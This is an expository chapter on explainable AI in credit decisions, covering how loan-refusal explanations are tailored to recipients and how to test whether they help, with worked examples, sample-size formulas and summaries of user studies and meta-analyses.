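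Selection can also unintentionally hide unfavourable facts. If the applicant says she can't change her late payments, a filter for changeable features would remove them, even if an error in the payment record caused the refusal. If officers consider postcodes irrelevant, a relevance filter would grey out the postcode even when the model was using it improperly. An auditor should always see the unfiltered explanation. For everyone else, the software should keep any feature that lowered the score or that could reverse the decision on its own.

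Adapting to traits also requires a profile of the person. Conati and colleagues note that software can detect some personality traits and cognitive abilities from how someone uses an interface, so a lender could build a profile without asking. The lender would then be tempted to use information about an applicant's reading skill or conscientiousness in the credit decision too. Discrimination law often protects age and gender, so a lender that sorted applicants by either would have to defend treating them differently. Asking people which format they prefer avoids most of these problems. A lender that does keep a profile should store it apart from the credit file, tell the person about it and let her switch the adaptation off.

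Even harmless profiles can produce unequal results for people the model treats the same. Suppose two applicants each have an income of 42, a debt of 50 and two late payments, one of which the lender recorded by mistake. The software classes one applicant as a weak reader and sends her a short letter that mentions only her debt. The other gets the full letter, finds the mistake, and is approved with a score of 50.

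The lender can give every applicant the same facts and vary only the order, wording, format and extra detail, because an identical letter for everyone would be no use to applicants who can't read it. An auditor can test two versions of the letter by asking readers of each what would have got them the loan and what they should check.

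## Testing whether an explanation helps its recipient

If a lender has two drafts of the letter to the refused applicant, finding out which one helps applicants takes more work than asking a few colleagues which they prefer. Most of that work comes before anyone reads a letter. The researcher states what the letter should help people do, picks a measure that matches, decides what to compare the letter with, and works out how many people to recruit. The researcher then runs the test and interprets the result, which is easy to read too much into.

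### From an aim to a measure

A testable aim for an explanation specifies a person, a task and a right answer, as in "a refused applicant should be able to pick a change that would have got her the loan." "Applicants should understand the decision" is too vague to test. An explanation for a loan officer needs a different aim, such as helping the officer catch refusals that rest on a mistake in the record without overruling sound ones. These aims need different measures, and no measure captures everything relevant.

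| Measure | What the researcher records in the loan case | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | How clear or useful she rates the letter | Whether she understood it |
| Comprehension | Her answers to questions that the letter settles | Whether she reads more into the letter than it contains |
| Out-of-scope recognition | Whether she notices that the letter can't settle a question | Whether she can use what the letter does contain |
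| Forward simulation | Her prediction of the model's output for an applicant | Whether she used the explanation or common sense |
| Counterfactual simulation | Her prediction of how the output changes when an input does | Whether she could make that change herself |
| Decision accuracy | How often the officer's final decision is right | How the officer copes when the model is wrong |
| Over-reliance and under-reliance | How often the officer accepts wrong advice or rejects right advice | What each kind of mistake costs |
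| Success in acting on advice | Whether applicants who received the letter later get a loan | Whether the letter, money or a retrained model made the difference |

Counterfactual simulation, unlike forward simulation, starts from a case whose output the person already knows. For instance, the researcher tells the person that an applicant with an income of 35, a debt of 35 and two late payments got the loan, then asks what would happen if her debt were 45. The correct answer is that the lender would refuse her, with a score of 37.5.

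Both kinds of simulation test whether people understand the model. Xuan and colleagues point out that this doesn't establish whether people understand the explanation, because someone can misread the chart and still predict the model's output correctly. The two measures listed above the simulations in the table test whether people understand the explanation.

Trust usually belongs in the top row. *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems*, a review of 229 papers, reports that researchers mostly measure trust by asking people, with few standard scales, but measure reliance by watching what people do. Behavior is the safer guide, because people can trust an unfair model less when they understand it better, as happened in the chart surveys.

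Whether applicants succeed when they act on the advice comes closest to measuring what they care about, but the researcher has to count everyone who received a letter, including those who didn't reapply. Suppose two letters each go to 100 people. After the first, 20 reapply and 16 get loans, while after the second, 50 reapply and 30 get loans. The first letter has the higher success rate among those who reapplied, 80% against 60%, but it led to about half as many loans.

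### Preferences that reversed with the task

Forward simulation is popular because it needs no experts and no real outcomes. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether results from forward simulation carry over to real decisions. They simulated an AI that judged from a photograph whether fat made up more than a given share of a meal's nutrients. Its explanations were either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

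In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In another, 102 people made their own judgments about the meals. Of these, 65 saw the AI's answer with both kinds of explanation, 19 saw the answer alone, and 18 had no AI.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by people predicting the AI | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred by people making their own decisions | 37% | 63% |
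| Correct predictions of the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The two forms were equally effective in the prediction task, so a designer who ran only that task would have chosen the photographs because people liked them. The decision-makers preferred the ingredients, so following their preference would have meant choosing the form that left people worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues think the tasks gave different results because people have to study an explanation to predict what the AI will do, but may only glance at it when making a decision.

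The researchers also watched 11 people make the same decisions while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the photographs, as people had in the prediction task, perhaps because talking made them think harder about the explanations. Asking people to think aloud is therefore useful for finding confusing wording in a draft letter, but it doesn't reliably show how people will behave when they read the letter alone.

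Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results, though always with one topic and a simulated AI. In the prediction task, participants saw the true fat content, and the AI was right for 75% of the meals, so anyone who ignored the explanation and always assumed the AI was right would have scored 75%. Participants averaged 64%. Before running a test, researchers should work out what someone could score without looking at the explanation.

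Which explanation does better overall also depends on how often the AI is wrong. It was wrong about a quarter of the meals, and the photographs came out slightly ahead, at 74.3% to 72.8%. If it had been wrong about one meal in twenty, the same results on right and wrong advice would put the ingredients ahead, at 79.4% to 77.3%. The gap when the AI was right wasn't statistically significant, so this reversal is only an illustration, but it is a good reason to report decisions on right and wrong advice separately. Cau and Spano also took the AI's confidence into account in their studies of loan approval and hiring.

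### Feeling that a case is easy

People with technical training can misjudge their own understanding just as badly. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) gave 46 people with experience in machine learning or data science either LIME or SHAP charts for a model that sorted Boston homes into three price classes. They labelled the features only F1 to F5 because people in a trial run had answered from their existing beliefs about things like crime rates.

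After studying explanations of the model's predictions for three homes, all participants answered four questions about each of two new homes. The model was confident about one new home, and the other was close to the border between classes. Of 20 people asked which home was harder, 15 named the one the model was confident about. None of those 15 answered the questions about the borderline home correctly.

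Overall comprehension did not differ significantly between LIME and SHAP. SHAP users scored lower on the borderline home (5.6) than on the other home (8.2), but everyone answered about the other home first, so tiredness or practice may have affected the scores. A later round added explanations of misclassified homes and of contrasting ones. The number of people who answered correctly rose from 4 to 15 among the 24 LIME users and from 7 to 12 among the 22 SHAP users. That round reused the same questions about the same homes, so some of the gain may come from practice.

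Another result shows why a simulation test should include the model's mistakes. On homes that the model had misclassified, 15 of the 22 SHAP users could often name the true price class but failed to predict the model's output. If the model had been right, the same answers would have looked as if they understood the model.

They gave 2 points for a right answer, deducted 1 for a wrong one, and gave 0 for "I do not know". This scoring is worth copying for questions with four options, where a blind guess loses a quarter of a point on average. With two options, a blind guess gains half a point on average, so the scoring would reward guessing.

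### How much could anyone gain?

Some tests fail because there was little to gain in the first place. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose calculating this beforehand. They imagine an ideal user who knows how often each situation occurs and always picks the action with the best average payoff. If $v$ is the information available, $a$ an action, $s$ the true situation and $u$ the payoff, the ideal user's average payoff is

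$$R_V = \mathbb{E}_v\Bigl[\max_a \mathbb{E}\bigl[u(a,s)\mid v\bigr]\Bigr]$$

The value of the information is the difference between this and what the ideal user would earn without it.

Their running example is a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. The loan officer must similarly decide whether to check a refused applicant's payment record. Suppose finding a mistake that caused the refusal is worth 1, a check that finds nothing is worth 0, and not checking is worth 0.3, because the officer can use the time elsewhere. Suppose also that 20 of every 100 refusals result from such a mistake.

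Without any information, the ideal user would earn 0.2 per case by checking every record and 0.3 by checking none, so they check none. An explanation could show whether an applicant would have been approved with one fewer late payment. If that is true of 40 of the 100 applicants, all 20 mistakes must be among them. The ideal user then checks those 40, finds mistakes in half of them, and earns 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.38 per case.

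The full file also shows whether an applicant has disputed a payment. Suppose 20 of the 40 have, and 16 of those 20 are right. Checking only the 20 who disputed a payment gives 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.40, the highest possible result.

| Who decides, and with what | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Ideal user with no information | 0.30 |
| Ideal user with the explanation alone | 0.38 |
| Ideal user with the full file | 0.40 |
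| Real officers with the full file | 0.34 |
| Real officers with the full file and the explanation | 0.36 |

An ideal user who has the full file gains nothing from the explanation. Guo and colleagues prove that this is always true, because the software computes the explanation from the file and the prediction. An explanation can help only because real people miss things in the file, and the last two rows, also invented, show how to measure that help. Officers without the explanation check 20 files and find 10 mistakes, which earns 0.34, or 0.06 less than the ideal user's 0.40. The explanation adds 0.02, a third of that gap. If officers had already been earning 0.40 without it, testing it would have been pointless because they would have had nothing left to gain.

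Guo and colleagues applied the method to two older studies. When people had to spot fake hotel reviews, their own judgements were poor and the explanations contained much that they had missed, and accuracy rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. When people judged whether product reviews were positive, the explanations added almost nothing to what they could already tell, and accuracy changed by no more than 2 points. The calculation fits both results, but Guo and colleagues made it after the results were known, so it has not yet been shown to predict results in advance.

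The hotel study also had a condition in which the heat map highlighted words at random. Even these random maps raised accuracy by 7 points, compared with 10 for heat maps made with LIME, and the margins of error overlap. A researcher who compared the LIME maps only with no explanation would have credited LIME with the full 10 points.

Other tasks leave much more room for improvement. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) analyses an experiment in which the AI's predictions alone carried about 65% of the value that an ideal user could have extracted. People's unaided decisions carried about 15%, and their decisions with the AI's help carried about 30%, so they left more than half the value of the predictions unused.

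The method needs a payoff for every outcome and a set of cases with known answers. With images or long texts, the software must also group similar cases, because otherwise the ideal user could memorise each case and look perfect.

### A test of the applicant's letter

The lender's draft letter gives the applicant the same three facts as before: she would have got the loan with a debt of 40 thousand, she would also have got it with one fewer late payment, and a higher income would have made no difference.

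The researcher randomly assigns participants to three groups. The first sees the application, the applicant's score and the pass mark, and its results show how well people do with common sense alone. The second also sees the letter. The third sees the three facts in a small table instead of the letter. If the second group does better than the first but only as well as the third, the facts helped and the prose added little.

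Everyone answers the questions below with "yes", "no" or "cannot tell from this explanation". The researcher should offer "I don't know" as a separate answer for readers who are unsure but don't mean that the letter lacks the answer. Apart from the changes named in each question, the application stays the same.

| Would she have got the loan... | Right answer from the letter | What the model does |
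|---|---|---|
| with a debt of 40 thousand? | Yes | Approves her with 55 |
| with one late payment? | Yes | Approves her with 50 |
| with an income of 60 thousand? | No | Refuses her with 40 |
| with a debt of 45 thousand? | Cannot tell | Refuses her with 42.5 |
| with a debt of 40 thousand and an income of 34 thousand? | Cannot tell | Refuses her with 49 |
| Would her brother, who owes 40 thousand, get a loan? | Cannot tell | Depends on his income and late payments |

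Someone who answers "no" for a debt of 45 thousand is right about the model, but didn't learn that from the letter. The researcher can mark answers against the middle column to test whether people understood the letter, or against the last column to test whether they know the model. Only the last column allows a fair comparison with people who saw just the score, because from a score alone the right answer to every question is "cannot tell". The researcher should also report results for the two halves of the table separately, because otherwise someone who always chose "cannot tell" would seem to have understood half the letter.

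The aim was to pick a change that works, and none of these questions quite matches it. The researcher therefore adds a main question with two options: "Which would have got her the loan, a better-paid job or paying off 10 thousand of debt?" Choosing the main question in advance stops anyone from later picking whichever one gives the best result.

People who guess will be right half the time. Suppose the lender thinks the letter is worth sending only if it raises this to 65%. The number of people needed in each group is

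$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the expected shares of right answers. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, which means that the test would detect a real rise of this size four times out of five. With 0.5 and 0.65, the result is 7.84 × 0.4775 / 0.0225, or about 167 people per group and 501 in all.

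Smaller differences require far more people to detect. Detecting that the letter beats the table by 70% to 65% would take about 1,370 people in each group. Asking each person more questions reduces the number needed. With $k$ questions of similar difficulty and a correlation of $\rho$ between one person's answers, the required number is multiplied by $[1+(k-1)\rho]/k$. Six questions with a correlation of 0.3 would reduce 167 to about 70.

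Suppose the test runs with 167 people per group, and 50% answer the main question correctly with the score alone, 64% with the table and 66% with the letter. The letter beats the score alone by 16 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6 to 26, so the letter helps. It beats the table by only 2 points, with an interval from about −8 to 12. The letter might be somewhat better or somewhat worse than the table, so the lender can choose between them on cost or recruit more people.

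The officer's version of the test requires cases in which the researcher knows the model's advice is wrong. Old loan files don't show which refusals were wrong, because nobody knows whether the refused applicants would have repaid. The researcher can instead add a false late payment to some files, along with a bank statement showing that the payment arrived on time, and count how many of the resulting refusals the officers catch.

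### What the pooled experiments found

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies in which people chose between two answers. Adding an explanation to AI advice improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations over the advice alone (confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If officers' accuracy had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the gain would be about 1.4 percentage points. A single experiment would need about 1,940 people per group to detect an effect this small, so it isn't surprising that individual studies disagree.

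Even this small gain may be an overestimate. It was 0.05 and not significant in studies with a low risk of bias, but 0.28 in those with a high risk. Compared with no help at all, advice with an explanation improved performance by 0.52, so most of the benefit seems to come from the advice itself. Haag found no significant difference between feature attributions, examples and counterfactuals.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) had reached a similar conclusion from 106 experiments, in which explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI did together. The same researchers' *AutoAnalysis* (2026) seems to contradict this. It pooled 420 papers on generative AI and found that people gained more from AI when it came with explanations.

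However, that gain is relative to people working without AI, and it comes from comparing different experiments. The studies with explanations may also have had better models or easier tasks. The researchers call the finding exploratory, and AI agents did the searching and data extraction with only small human checks. Haag's estimate is better evidence about explanations because it compares people who received the same kind of advice with and without an explanation.

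Including a group that sees only the AI's prediction can also show whether explanations do harm. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people in this group were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar among people given neutral explanations and lower among those given explanations written to persuade.

All of this applies much more to the loan officer than to the applicant. Haag left out studies in which people predicted a model's output, and the applicant's task is closer to prediction than to deciding who should get a loan, so a small average effect on decisions is no reason to deny her the letter.

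### Faults that make an explanation look better than it is

Haag's higher-risk studies often did not describe how they assigned people to groups, had no analysis plan written in advance, or excluded more than a tenth of their participants. Researchers can avoid all three problems with little effort, but faults in the design itself are harder to repair afterwards.

Many comparisons change both the content and the form of an explanation. If the lender tested its letter against the old bar chart, the letter would probably do better, but that could be because it contains facts the chart lacks. The lender might then pay for a language model to write prose when adding three numbers to the chart would have worked as well. Including the group that sees the facts in a table lets the lender check whether the prose itself helps.

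Studies often use crowd workers in place of experts. Buçinca and colleagues cite a scheme by Doshi-Velez and Kim that separates tests with experts on real tasks, tests with laypeople on simplified tasks, and tests without people. Laypeople are suitable readers for the applicant's letter, although they have no loan at stake. They are poor substitutes for loan officers, and testing with them could understate or overstate how much an explanation helps officers. In the newer analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, crowd workers gained less from AI than other participants did, but they also lack the experience that might lead an officer to reject a bad explanation.

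Some researchers show participants only cases in which the model is right. Participants then do best by agreeing every time, so any explanation that makes them agree more often will seem to improve their decisions. Such a test cannot detect over-reliance, however many people take part.

If people can still see the explanation during the test, right answers show only that they can read it. That is enough for a letter that the applicant can keep. But a lender that claims its officers have learnt how the model works should take the explanations away, wait a week, and ask the officers about applicants they haven't seen before.
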